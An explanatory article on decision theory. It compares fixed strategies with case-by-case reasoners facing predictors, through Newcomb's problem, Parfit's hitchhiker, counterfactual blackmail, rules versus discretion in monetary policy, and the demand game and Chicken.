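# When a fixed strategy beats a perfect case-by-case reasoner against a predictor

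## What are a fixed strategy, a perfect reasoner and a predictor?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among options when their outcomes are uncertain. Game theory deals with choices whose results also depend on what other players choose. In both, a good player is usually taken to be one who works out what each option would bring about and picks the best. In a small family of problems, that player does worse than one who follows a single fixed rule without calculating anything. In all of these problems, another party predicts what the player will do and acts on the prediction.

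An *action* is one thing a player can do at a given moment, such as taking a box or naming a price. A *policy* is a complete plan that assigns an action to every observation the player might make, such as "carry an umbrella if the sky is grey, otherwise leave it at home". A *best response* is the action that gives a player the best outcome, given what the other player does.

A *fixed strategy* is a rule that gives the same output whatever the player learns or calculates during the game, such as "always carry the umbrella." The extreme case is a rock with a number painted on it, entered in a game where players name numbers. The rock cannot choose, but the number is its output, and other players can easily predict it.

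Unlike the rock, the *case-by-case reasoner* always takes the action with the best expected consequences, given what it knows at that moment. It is *perfect* in the sense that it makes no errors of logic or calculation. It may not know facts that others have hidden from it, and it can't control what others expect of it. For example, a flawless chess player can't make an opponent believe that it will play badly.

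A *predictor* is anything whose behaviour affects the player's payoff and depends on a forecast of what the player will do. A fallible predictor can still produce the standard puzzle. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives the example of a program dealing with its own programmers, who know its workings well enough to predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them.

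### Newcomb's problem

The standard puzzle comes from the physicist William Newcomb, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. A player faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a reliable predictor examined the player and forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left that box empty otherwise. The player knows all of this except the forecast.

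| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

One way to decide is to ask how much money to expect on the supposition that one makes each choice. Let *p* be the probability that the forecast is right, the same for people who take one box and people who take both. Then:

- One box: *p* × 1,000,000 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = 1,000,000*p*
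- Both boxes: *p* × 1,000 + (1 − *p*) × 1,001,000 = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*p*

One-boxing comes out ahead when 2,000,000*p* > 1,001,000, that is, when *p* > 0.5005. A predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough.

| Accuracy *p* | Expected from one box | Expected from both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
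| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The threshold is so low because the large prize, a million, is a thousand times the small one. With a small prize *x* and a large prize *z*, the break-even accuracy is 1/2 + *x*/(2*z*), so a large prize only ten times the small one would raise it to 0.55. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6, but the statistician Radford Neal, in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), expects that many people would still take one.

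The calculation assumes that *p* is the right probability for this player, given everything the player knows, and not just an average over past players. Neal discusses a story in which an oracle with a 99% record asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes. She can therefore work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty. This means she can no longer use the 99% figure to predict what one-boxing would bring, so she isn't really facing Newcomb's problem.

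The opposing argument doesn't use probabilities. By the time the player chooses, the million is either in the opaque box or not. Taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if it is there, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it isn't. Two-boxing is $1,000 better in either case, so game theorists say that it *dominates* one-boxing. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and will signal which choice leaves the player richer. The friend will signal "both" whatever the box contains. The player knows this in advance and can therefore follow the advice without seeing the signal, or even without having the friend.

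### Four approaches and their verdicts

According to *causal decision theory* (CDT), an agent should choose the action with the best expected causal effects. Let *q* be the player's probability that the million is already in the box. The choice cannot affect *q*, so the expected payoff under CDT is 1,000,000*q* for one-boxing and 1,000,000*q* + 1,000 for two-boxing. Under CDT, the player should therefore take both boxes for every *q*, even if the predictor is certain to be right. The perfect case-by-case reasoner is usually a CDT agent.

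*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) holds that one should choose the action that would be the best news to learn one had taken. Learning that one had taken a single box would be good news about its contents, so EDT follows the calculation with *p* and recommends one box whenever *p* exceeds 0.5005. But EDT still evaluates one action at a time, given what the player already knows. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) show in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* that EDT therefore takes both boxes, as CDT does, when both are transparent and the player can see the million, because the player learns nothing more about the million by choosing.

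*Policy selection*, or updateless choice, means choosing the policy that looks best before any observation and then carrying it out. The idea grew out of Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). McAllister's *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (2011) describes a version that computes the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs, stores the best one, and uses it to choose the output when an input arrives. In Newcomb's original problem, the player observes nothing informative, so there are only two policies to compare, and one-boxing wins if the predictor is accurate enough. When both boxes are transparent, a player using policy selection still takes one box, because they chose the policy before looking.

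The *logical decision theories* include timeless, updateless and functional decision theory (TDT, UDT and FDT), so they overlap with policy selection. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* states their common principle: "Decide as though you are choosing the logical output of your decision algorithm." *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) compares the player and predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither influences the other, but if both work, they give the same answer to 6288 + 1048. A predictor with a good model of the player is in effect running the player's own calculation. Under these theories, the player should therefore choose the result that would be best wherever that calculation runs, which is to take one box.

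FDT's reason differs from EDT's, as a second puzzle shows. Suppose a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking is harmless. An agent following standard EDT doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion and therefore of cancer, but one following FDT does, because the lesion contains no model of anyone's decision.

Philosophers do not agree on any of these answers. In a 2020 survey reported in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

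### When a reasoner can copy a rule

In ordinary problems, a rule cannot earn more than a perfect reasoner, because the reasoner could always do whatever the rule does. Suppose the payoff depends only on the action, and write *f*(*a*) for the expected payoff of action *a*. A rule that always outputs *r* earns *f*(*r*). The reasoner evaluates every action, including *r*, and takes the one with the highest value, so it earns at least *f*(*r*). *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares this kind of agent to someone playing a video game. The game is a fixed function from button presses to results, and the player is outside it. The guarantee also holds for games with many moves. Marcus Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002) notes that in a known environment no policy has a higher expected reward than the optimal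 one.

With a predictor, the payoff becomes *f*(*a*, *π*), where *a* is the player's action and *π* is the policy that the predictor expects. By the time the case-by-case reasoner reaches the boxes, *π* is fixed, and two-boxing pays $1,000 more for either value of *π*. But if the predictor is nearly always right, *a* almost always matches *π*, so players almost always receive either *f*(one, one) = $1,000,000 or *f*(both, both) = $1,000.

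A mechanical claw that can lift only the opaque box gets a million, because the predictor easily foresees what it will do. The reasoner can also take only the opaque box, but the predictor has already forecast that it will take both, so the box is empty. To get the million, the reasoner needed the predictor to foresee it taking only the opaque box, and no calculation at the moment of choice can change the forecast.

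The statistician Arvid Sjölander formalizes this point in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026). Sjölander imagines a policy-maker who can install one decision theory across a whole population and wants the highest average payoff. If people's beliefs are correct and a decision theory affects payoffs only through the act it recommends, CDT does at least as well as any theory that has everyone take the same act. A theory that tailors the act to each person can do better. Newcomb's problem violates the second condition because the predictor may respond to the theory itself.

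Let Δ be the amount by which installing CDT instead of EDT raises the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing. CDT earns more if Δ is below *x*/*z*, which is 0.001 with the usual sums, and EDT earns more if Δ is above it. If the predictor adapts to the installed theory and is right with probability *p* in both cases, then Δ = 2*p* − 1, so Δ is above 0.001 when *p* is above the old threshold of 0.5005.

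But Δ measures a causal effect, and a good track record doesn't prove there is one. A predictor that looks only at age, sex and education could have an impressive record, because those traits correlate with how people choose. Installing a new decision theory wouldn't change the predictor's forecasts, so Δ would be zero and CDT would earn $1,000 more. The guarantee fails only when the environment responds to the policy itself, not merely to something that correlates with it.

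### Three meanings of "beats"

A claim that a fixed strategy "beats" a perfect reasoner can mean three things, and arguments often slide between them.

"Beating" can mean earning more than the opponent. In the demand game, two players each name a share of a pot, and both get nothing if the shares add up to more than the pot. A player who has already written down a demand for nine out of ten can leave a flawless predictor with one. This comparison doesn't work in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor isn't playing for money.

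Beating another player can mean earning more than they would in the same position, under the same rules and with the same predictor. The claw does this. The philosopher Ian Wells describes two people who face Newcomb's problem every month. Eva takes one box and nearly always makes $1,000,000, while Casey takes both and nearly always makes $1,000, and two-boxers accept these figures.

They dispute whether Eva made the more rational choice. David Lewis, a two-boxer, replied in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that people like Casey never had a million to choose, because the predictor had reserved the riches for the irrational. Lewis admitted that this reply would not move a committed one-boxer, and he called the result a standoff. On the evidential view, a choice is rational once the player expects a reliable predictor to reward it richly enough, so a predictor cannot openly set out to reward irrationality.

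Wells's *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* sides with Lewis and offers a case where being richer is clearly not evidence of choosing better. An observer puts the million in the opaque box for people with blue eyes. Blue-eyed Blue takes one box, green-eyed Green takes both, and Blue grows far richer despite leaving $1,000 behind every month. In other cases, wealth is good evidence of sound choices. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a box holds a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice, and players may take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. On average, those who take it for free gain $1,000 and those who pay lose $2,000, and the difference comes from their choices.

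Yudkowsky and Soares object to treating Newcomb's problem like the first of these, because its predictor responds to the decision itself and anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box. Whether that makes the contest fair is a separate dispute.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* also describes a position between the camps. On this view, a rational person who expects to meet the predictor should cultivate a disposition to take one box, because the disposition will lead the predictor to make the favourable forecast. The act of taking one box is still irrational.

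## Why can a rule earn more than the best choice at every step?

Cultivating a disposition to take one box is similar to trying to be the kind of person who keeps promises. Keeping a promise often means giving something up after you have already received the benefit. A reasoner who reconsiders at that point will break the promise, and anyone who foresees this will not rely on the promise.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

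The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines that his car has broken down at midnight in a desert. He offers the only other driver around a large reward, payable on arrival, to take him home. He cannot lie convincingly, and he never does anything he believes will be worse for himself. Once home he would gain nothing by paying, so he knows he wouldn't pay. The driver can tell, and she leaves him there for the night.

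Yudkowsky and Soares put figures on a deadlier version. The fare is $1,000, dying in the desert is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. The case-by-case reasoner's trouble is easiest to follow backwards:

1. In town, the ride is over and nothing can undo it. Paying costs $1,000 and brings nothing, so the reasoner keeps the money. An agent following EDT does the same, because it already knows that it is safe, and paying would only be news that it was $1,000 poorer.
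2. In the desert, the reasoner makes no errors, so it foresees what it will do in town. It knows that "I will pay you" would be a lie.
3. The driver almost certainly detects the lie and drives off.

Parfit argues that the hitchhiker can't decide in the desert to keep the promise, because nobody can decide to do what they know they will not do. A less perfect reasoner who hadn't thought ahead could promise sincerely, pass the lie detector, and notice only in town that paying would gain them nothing. The driver in the wiki entry *Parfit's Hitchhiker* guards against this by also asking "Have you really thought through what you'll do?" and watching the hitchhiker's face.

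Count being left in the desert as zero, and suppose the driver correctly forecasts what the hitchhiker would do in town with probability 0.99. Then the average results are:

- A hitchhiker who would pay: 0.99 × (1,000,000 − 1,000) = $989,010
- A hitchhiker who would not: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,000

The driver could be far worse at reading faces. Being someone who pays is better at any accuracy above about 0.50025.

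The reasoner loses without making a bad choice at either step. In town, keeping $1,000 is better than handing it over. In the desert, nothing the hitchhiker says will persuade a driver who knows the hitchhiker won't pay. But the driver's decision in the desert depends on what the hitchhiker would do in town, and once in town, a reasoner who looks only at the consequences of the present choice has no reason to take that into account.

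### Seeing the million first

Newcomb's problem has the same structure if both boxes are transparent. The predictor now puts $1,000,000 in the large box if it forecasts that the player, on seeing the million there, would leave the other $1,000 behind. Otherwise it leaves the large box empty. The player may see a full box or an empty one, so there are four possible policies. With a 99% accurate predictor, they earn:

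| If the large box is full | If it is empty | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the large box | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take only the large box | Take only the large box | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take only the large box | $10,010 |

CDT and EDT agents take both boxes whatever they see, since taking both always pays $1,000 more. But they see a full box only when the predictor makes a mistake, so they average 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000.

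The best policy earns 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010. A fixed strategy of always taking only the large box earns $10 less, because it leaves the $1,000 behind when the predictor wrongly leaves the large box empty. Nearly all of the advantage comes from what the player would do on seeing the million.

Adding $1,000 to every outcome in the desert gives the payoffs of the transparent boxes, with paying the driver corresponding to the best policy here and keeping the money corresponding to taking both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares ask why some philosophers would nevertheless pay the driver but take both boxes. They suggest that death in a desert is more vivid than an empty box, or that cheating a rescuer seems immoral. If they are right, intuitions about either case deserve little weight on their own.

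An EDT agent would also pay for a blindfold in this game. Without seeing the boxes, it would face the ordinary Newcomb's problem, take one box and average $990,000. If the predictor foresaw the blindfold, wearing it would be worth up to $979,000. Yudkowsky and Soares find this alarming, since an agent should be able to ignore harmful information.

### Refusing a blackmailer

The winning rule can also be to refuse a demand. In the *counterfactual blackmail* problem of Soares and Fallenstein, an AI agent has grown rich on the stock market, and a researcher with its source code can predict its behaviour perfectly. The researcher has written a virus that would crash the market and cost the agent and the researcher at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays dormant for a day, during which the agent can stop it only by wiring the researcher $100 million. The researcher will release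 the virus only if quite sure that the agent will pay.

Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays $100 million to avoid losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this, releases the virus and collects the money. An agent that would refuse loses nothing, because the researcher never releases the virus. Unlike the hitchhiker who hands over $1,000, the refusing agent never has to carry out its costly rule.

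That is only true with a perfect predictor. Suppose the researcher misjudges the agent with probability *e*, releasing the virus against a refuser or sparing a payer. The refuser then loses $150*e* million on average, and the payer loses $100(1 − *e*) million. Refusing is still better if *e* is below 0.4, but the refuser will sometimes have to let the market crash when paying $100 million would have prevented it.

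### Rules and discretion in economics

Governments face the same problem because citizens plan around what they expect the government to do. Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) gives the example of a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. If people do build there, the best remaining option is to protect them with expensive dams and levees. People know that a government that always takes the best remaining option will build the levees, so they build the houses. If they knew that the government would never build levees, they would stay away. Patents are more like the hitchhiker's promise. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but inventors who expect that policy have less reason to invent.

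Fischer (1988) recalls that until 1977 the case for binding rules in monetary policy looked weak, because a central bank with discretion could adopt whatever policy a good rule required. This is the argument that a perfect reasoner can copy any rule. Kydland and Prescott answered that economic planning is a game against rational people rather than against nature.

Their two-period version shows what discretion leaves out. Let *S* be social welfare, *g*₂ the government's policy in the second period, and *x*₁ and *x*₂ the public's decisions in each period. A government that chooses *g*₂ when the time comes treats *x*₁ as settled, so it chooses *g*₂ to satisfy:

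∂*S*/∂*g*₂ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*x*₂/∂*g*₂) = 0

The best plan made at the outset satisfies the same equation with one more term on the left:

(∂*x*₁/∂*g*₂) × [∂*S*/∂*x*₁ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*x*₂/∂*x*₁)]

The factor ∂*x*₁/∂*g*₂ measures how much the public's earlier decision changes with the later policy it expects. If this factor is zero, or if the change makes no difference to welfare, discretion does as well as the best plan. Otherwise it does worse. Kydland and Prescott stress that the government considers the whole future at each step, so it isn't short-sighted. The problem arises even if the public can predict policy only partially. Economists call it the time consistency problem, and the two men received the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics partly for this paper.

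Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, use a version that is simple enough to solve by hand. Let π now stand for the inflation rate and πᵉ for the rate that the public expects. The central bank wants to minimize this loss, where *a* and *b* are positive:

loss = (*a*/2)π² − *b*(π − πᵉ)

The first term is the harm from inflation, which grows faster as inflation rises. The second is the benefit of inflation being higher than people expected, which lowers unemployment and shrinks the government's debts in real terms.

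A bank with discretion takes πᵉ as given. The derivative of its loss with respect to π is *a*π − *b*, so it minimizes the loss by setting π = *b*/*a*. The public can do the same calculation, so it expects *b*/*a*. Inflation is then no surprise, so the bank gains nothing from it and suffers a loss of *b*²/(2*a*). If a binding rule holds inflation at zero and the public knows it, then π = πᵉ = 0 and the loss is zero.

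For example, with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 2, discretion leads to 4% inflation. The bank's possible losses are:

| | Public expects 0% | Public expects 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Bank chooses 0% | 0 | 8 |
| Bank chooses 4% | −4 (a gain) | 4 |

Choosing 4% improves the bank's result by 4 in either column, just as taking both boxes always adds $1,000. But if the public forecasts correctly, the bank gets either 0 or 4, and 0 is better. The philosopher John Broome noticed the resemblance in 1990. *Newcomb dilemma in development management* (Ziegler, 2020) quotes his remark that the government's dilemma has "exactly the form" of Newcomb's problem and adds illustrative figures. Leaving the money supply alone is worth 9 if the public expected that and 0 if it didn't. Expanding the supply is worth 10 if the public didn't expect it and 1 if it did. If the public is right 70% of the time, leaving the supply alone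 averages 6.3 and expanding it averages 3.7.

Ziegler also reports a reply from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who argues that the bank knows everything the public used to make its forecast, and more. Once the bank takes all this into account, its own choice is no further evidence of what the public expects, so it should expand. Like Neal's philosophy student, it can't apply the predictor's general track record to itself. This argument may well settle what a bank with discretion should do when it chooses, but it doesn't give that bank the better result, because the public still expects it to expand.

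The problem doesn't depend on a conflict of interest either. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that it arises even in a society of identical households. In Barro and Gordon's model, too, the bank's loss reflects the preferences of a representative member of the public. The bank and the people predicting it therefore want the same thing, unlike the blackmailer, who wants the agent's money.

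Repetition can partly replace a binding rule. Barro and Gordon suppose that if the bank breaks its word, the public expects the discretionary inflation rate for one period and then trusts the bank again. By breaking a zero-inflation rule, the bank gains *b*²/2*a* now and loses the same amount next period. It discounts the later loss by a factor *q* below 1, so it always gains overall by breaking the rule. A rule that allows a little inflation is less tempting to break. The lowest rate that the bank will stick to is (*b*/*a*)(1 − *q*)/(1 + *q*), which is about 0.21% in the example above if *q* is 0.9. Repetition can't help the hitchhiker, who meets the driver only once.

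### Binding oneself

The hitchhiker could sign a contract with a penalty of more than $1,000 for not paying. Paying would then be the hitchhiker's best choice after reaching town, so the driver could count on it. The economist Thomas Schelling made this tactic famous in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), where he argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up options.

Parfit bases a grimmer example on Schelling's idea. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. Opening it is dangerous too, because the robber may then kill the whole family to stop them from identifying his car. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. Threats and torture no longer work on him, so the robber has nothing to gain by staying.

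An obvious objection is that the man now behaves irrationally. Parfit agrees, and in a later version of the story the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. But Parfit argues that taking the drug was rational even though the acts that followed were not, and he calls this "rational irrationality". He sees no contradiction in a theory under which people should make themselves act against it. The contract avoids the objection because it changes the payoffs and makes the last step worthwhile, but it needs a court to enforce it.

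The philosopher David Gauthier wanted to do without courts and drugs. According to MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that it is rational to become disposed to cooperate with people who share that disposition, and then rational to act on it. Gauthier called someone with this disposition a *constrained maximizer*. Constrained maximizers pass up some gains from cheating, but they can join agreements that exclude known cheats.

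Gauthier assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can often, but not always, detect their real intentions. How often others must detect them for cooperation to be the better policy depends on the payoffs. Suppose two people each get 2 if they both cooperate and 1 if neither does, while a lone cheat gets 3 and the victim gets 0. A player's partners cooperate only if they judge the player to be a cooperator, and they judge correctly with probability *t*. Always cooperating then earns 2*t* on average, and always cheating earns 3(1 − *t*) + *t*, or 3 − 2*t*. Cooperating is better only if *t* is above 0.75, which is much higher than the accuracy required in Newcomb's problem.

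Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, objects that a disposition can be worth having and still be foolish to act on. In his example, two people share a desert island, and neither can hide their intentions. One keeps threatening to explode a bomb to enslave the other, whose only defence is to become someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier once accepted that it would be rational to ignore even this threat. He later held that people need not stick to a disposition that has clearly failed to make their lives go better.

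Parfit thinks this isn't enough, because the disposition might have saved the islander's life last year and still be fatal today. Gauthier could instead require a disposition to be useful at the moment of acting, but then his argument would no longer cover promises, because the hitchhiker's disposition to pay is useful in the desert but only costs them $1,000 once they are in town.

In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier proposed another test. One of its principles, as listed by MacIntosh (2022), is that people should not carry out an intention if they expect to end up worse off than if they had never formed it. The hitchhiker's payment passes this test, since without the intention to pay they would probably have died. Refusing the blackmailer can fail it. If the researcher releases the virus by mistake, a refuser loses $150 million, while an agent that had never intended to refuse would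 have paid $100 million. Under this test the agent should therefore pay, and a researcher who knew this would have good reason to release the virus.

The philosopher Edward McClennen, whose *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) Gauthier cites, defended *resolute choice*. A myopic hitchhiker plans to pay but changes their mind in town. A sophisticated one foresees this and gives up on the plan. A resolute one pays because paying was part of the best plan. The objection is that the plan was only a means of getting a ride, and the ride is over. McClennen replied that he saw no reason to treat the choice in town as if the story had begun there. A resolute chooser counts having adopted the plan as a reason to carry it out, and does better by their own standards than a sophisticated one.

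Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle tests whether people can form such intentions at will. A billionaire will pay a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make them ill for a day, but they don't have to drink it to get the money. Levy argues in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* that a good reason to form the intention doesn't become a good reason to drink. Levy rejects both Gauthier's argument and the suggestion that forming the intention amounts to a promise to oneself.

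Parfit points out that he and Gauthier agree that people should acquire the profitable disposition, and that they differ only over whether acting on it is rational. The objection about the last step is therefore compatible with the rule-follower earning more. Accepting the objection can still be a practical disadvantage, because someone who believes that paying would be irrational may be unable to intend to pay without drugs or hypnosis. Parfit allows that believing the act is rational might make the disposition easier to acquire, but he denies that a belief's usefulness makes it true.

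Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if it is rational to bind oneself in advance, it is also rational to act predictably as though one had. Binding takes foresight and sometimes money, neither of which is needed to act this way. They acknowledge that some causal decision theorists accept that a rational agent's later choices may conflict with its earlier plans, but they would rather call a method of choosing "rational" only if, under the best theory of choice, an agent should keep using it.

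### What policy selection repairs

Choosing case by case is itself a policy. In *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, Barro and Gordon (1981) make a similar point about central banks, defining discretion as the kind of rule that gives no guarantees about the government's future behaviour. Policy selection compares this policy with all the others and picks the one with the highest expected payoff, including the effect of the predictor's reaction to it. An agent that chooses this way earns at least as much, on average, as any fixed rule or case-by-case reasoner whose policy is among those compared. A perfect reasoner can therefore match any rule if it chooses among whole policies instead of single actions. Soares and Fallenstein, who trace policy selection partly to *Assure and Threaten*, note that an agent that picks the best action after each observation cannot always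 act as policy selection would require.

With policy selection, the hitchhiker pays without a contract, and the stock-trading agent refuses the blackmailer even if the virus is already out. The central bank evaluates each steady inflation rate assuming the public forecasts it correctly, rather than taking πᵉ as given. Its loss is then (*a*/2)π², which is lowest at zero inflation, so the bank chooses zero without any law to compel it.

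This works only if the forecast responds to the policy. If the public kept expecting 4% inflation from a bank that had settled on zero, the bank would lose 8 instead of 4. In the transparent-box game, the forecast responds because the predictor examines the player's policy before filling the boxes. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an agent can therefore take one box there by choosing its policy on ordinary causal grounds, without FDT's notion of logical dependence.

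Soares and Fallenstein describe a harder variant, *retro blackmail*, in which the researcher predicts the agent from a copy of its original source code. The agent can modify itself after the researcher obtains the copy but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. Even with policy selection, an agent that counts only causal effects pays, because it can no longer change the copy.

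## How can writing down "nine" beat a perfect predictor?

In the blackmail problems, the agent loses money to someone who can predict its choices. In the demand game, the case-by-case reasoner is itself the predictor, and it still gets the smaller share.

The puzzle comes from Vladimir Slepnev, posting as cousin_it (2010), who called it "the stupid winner paradox" in *Another attempt to explain UDT*. Two superintelligent players who have to divide $10 can presumably agree to take $5 each. But a human playing against a superintelligence can demand $9, and the superintelligence will foresee this and settle for the remaining $1.

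Soares and Fallenstein retell the game with exact rules. Each player writes down a whole number from 0 to 10 and gets that many dollars, but if the two numbers add up to more than 10, both players get nothing. If they write 4 and 3, they get $4 and $3, and nobody gets the other $3.

One player is a human, and the other is an agent that follows UDT and can fully simulate the human. The human doesn't really know how UDT works, but remembers hearing that it is a very powerful predictor. They expect the agent to foresee a 9 and answer with a 1, so they write 9, and the agent does write 1. Soares and Fallenstein find this result uncomfortable because the player with more predictive power does worse than the "dumber" one.

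### Why the predictor writes 1

Suppose the human writes *h* and the predictor foresees it. If the predictor writes a number up to 10 − *h*, it gets that many dollars, and if it writes a higher number, it gets nothing. Its best response is therefore 10 − *h*. If the human writes 9, the predictor gets $1 by writing 1 and nothing by writing any other number.

A human who expects this response will get whatever they write, up to 9. Writing 10 is riskier because the predictor then gets nothing whatever it does, so it has no reason to write 0, the only number that would let the human collect. If the predictor picked one of the eleven numbers at random, the human would average about 91 cents. By writing 9, the human gives up one dollar of the pot but gives the predictor a reason to write 1.

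The rules alone don't favour either player. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. This game has twelve if neither player randomizes. Eleven are the pairs that add up to exactly 10, from 0 and 10 to 10 and 0. In the twelfth, both players write 10 and get nothing, and neither could get more by writing a different number. Nine and one and five and five are both equilibria, but two players who knew nothing about each other would have an obvious reason to choose the equal split.

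Foresight removes this symmetry. If the predictor always gives its best response, the human in effect decides which equilibrium occurs. The same thing would happen between two ordinary people if one showed the other a 9 and left the room.

Economists call this advantage *Stackelberg leadership*, after Heinrich von Stackelberg's model of two competing firms. Suppose two firms can make a product at no cost, and its price in dollars is 12 minus the total number of units they sell. If they choose their quantities at the same time, each sells 4 units at $4 and earns $16. If one firm can commit to a quantity first, it does best to sell 6 units. The other firm's best response is to sell 3, so the price falls to $3, and the first firm earns $18 while the second earns $9. The second firm earns $7 less than before, even though it now knows its rival's quantity before choosing its own.

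The leader doesn't have to move first in time. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide $10, and if the other rejects the split, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer, so the proposer can keep nearly everything. But if the responder has firmly decided to reject anything below $9, and the proposer is a perfect predictor, the proposer will offer $9. A commenter on a post by Gram_Stone (2015), *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, notes that the predictor does better against this responder than other proposers would, because they wouldn't know they had to offer so much. But a responder facing one of those other proposers would have had no reason to make that decision.

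Another commenter objects that the human in the demand game is also a perfect predictor, since they correctly forecast that the other player will write 1. Gram_Stone replies that the two predict in different ways. The human reasons in general terms about how the other player must work, and forecasts that it will follow the policy "write 10 minus whatever I foresee". The predictor can work out each thing the human will do, including the number they will write. Only the predictor's number depends on what the other player writes.

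Being known to refuse unfair splits would protect the predictor, because the human would then do badly by writing 9. Policy selection does not provide this protection in the version of UDT that Soares and Fallenstein analyse, because it sets aside only what an agent observes, and this agent calculates the human's number.

### A rock with $9 painted on it

The predictor's calculation uses only the human's number, not the reasoning behind it. An online essay, *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational*, therefore replaces the human with a rock that has $9 painted on it. The opponent follows a logical decision theory (LDT) and knows it is playing against the rock. It gets $1 if it names $1 and nothing if it names more, so it names $1 and the rock gets $9.

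The essay compares the rock with other players who might face the same opponent:

| Player facing the LDT agent | Earnings |
|---|---|
| Rock with $9 painted on it | $9 |
| Another LDT agent | At most $5 on average |
| CDT agent | $1 |

The middle figure follows from symmetry. Two identical players in identical positions have the same average earnings, and together they can't earn more than $10. The CDT agent does badly because the LDT agent demands $9 from it, knowing that it will take the remaining dollar. The LDT agent therefore treats the CDT agent just as the rock treats the LDT agent. (The essay uses the example in a proof that no agent does best in every game.)

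The rock does well only if its opponent adjusts. It gets nothing against a second $9 rock or against someone who always writes 5.

Bargaining theorists have studied similar players for decades. The economist Anna Sanktjohanser describes models in which each bargainer has a small probability of being a "behavioral type", who can only make a fixed demand and refuse anything less. In *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* (1997), Ellingsen calls players "obstinate" if their demands don't depend on the opponent and "sophisticated" if they adapt to what they expect the opponent to do. In these terms, the demand game pits an obstinate player against a sophisticated one.

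Whether the 9 comes from a rock or a person does matter for deciding if the result is surprising. Replying to cousin_it, Vladimir Nesov argued that nobody should be surprised, because the paradox merely stipulates that the weaker player is "a $9 rock". Wei Dai disagreed thirteen years later. On Dai's account, the weaker player reasons as follows: the opponent will simulate me and then give its best response to whatever I decide, so I should demand $9.

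The players get $9 and $1 in both cases, but the predictor's willingness to give in costs it nothing against the rock and possibly $4 against the human. The number on the rock would be 9 whatever the predictor was like, so nobody could have earned more than $1 against it. The human wrote 9 because they expected the predictor to give in. They would have had no reason to write more than 5 against an opponent known to insist on $5.

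### Chicken with a rock on the accelerator

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. The table ranks the outcomes for each driver from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the first driver's rank given first:

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver swerves** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **First driver goes straight** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

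If a rock resting on the accelerator replaces the first driver, the second driver can see that the car will not turn and must choose between swerving, which ranks 2, and crashing, which ranks 1. They swerve, and the rock's side gets its best outcome. As in the demand game, the calculation is the same if the first driver is a person and the second can foresee that this person will go straight. A commenter on Gram_Stone's post concludes that "if you play Chicken with God, then God loses."

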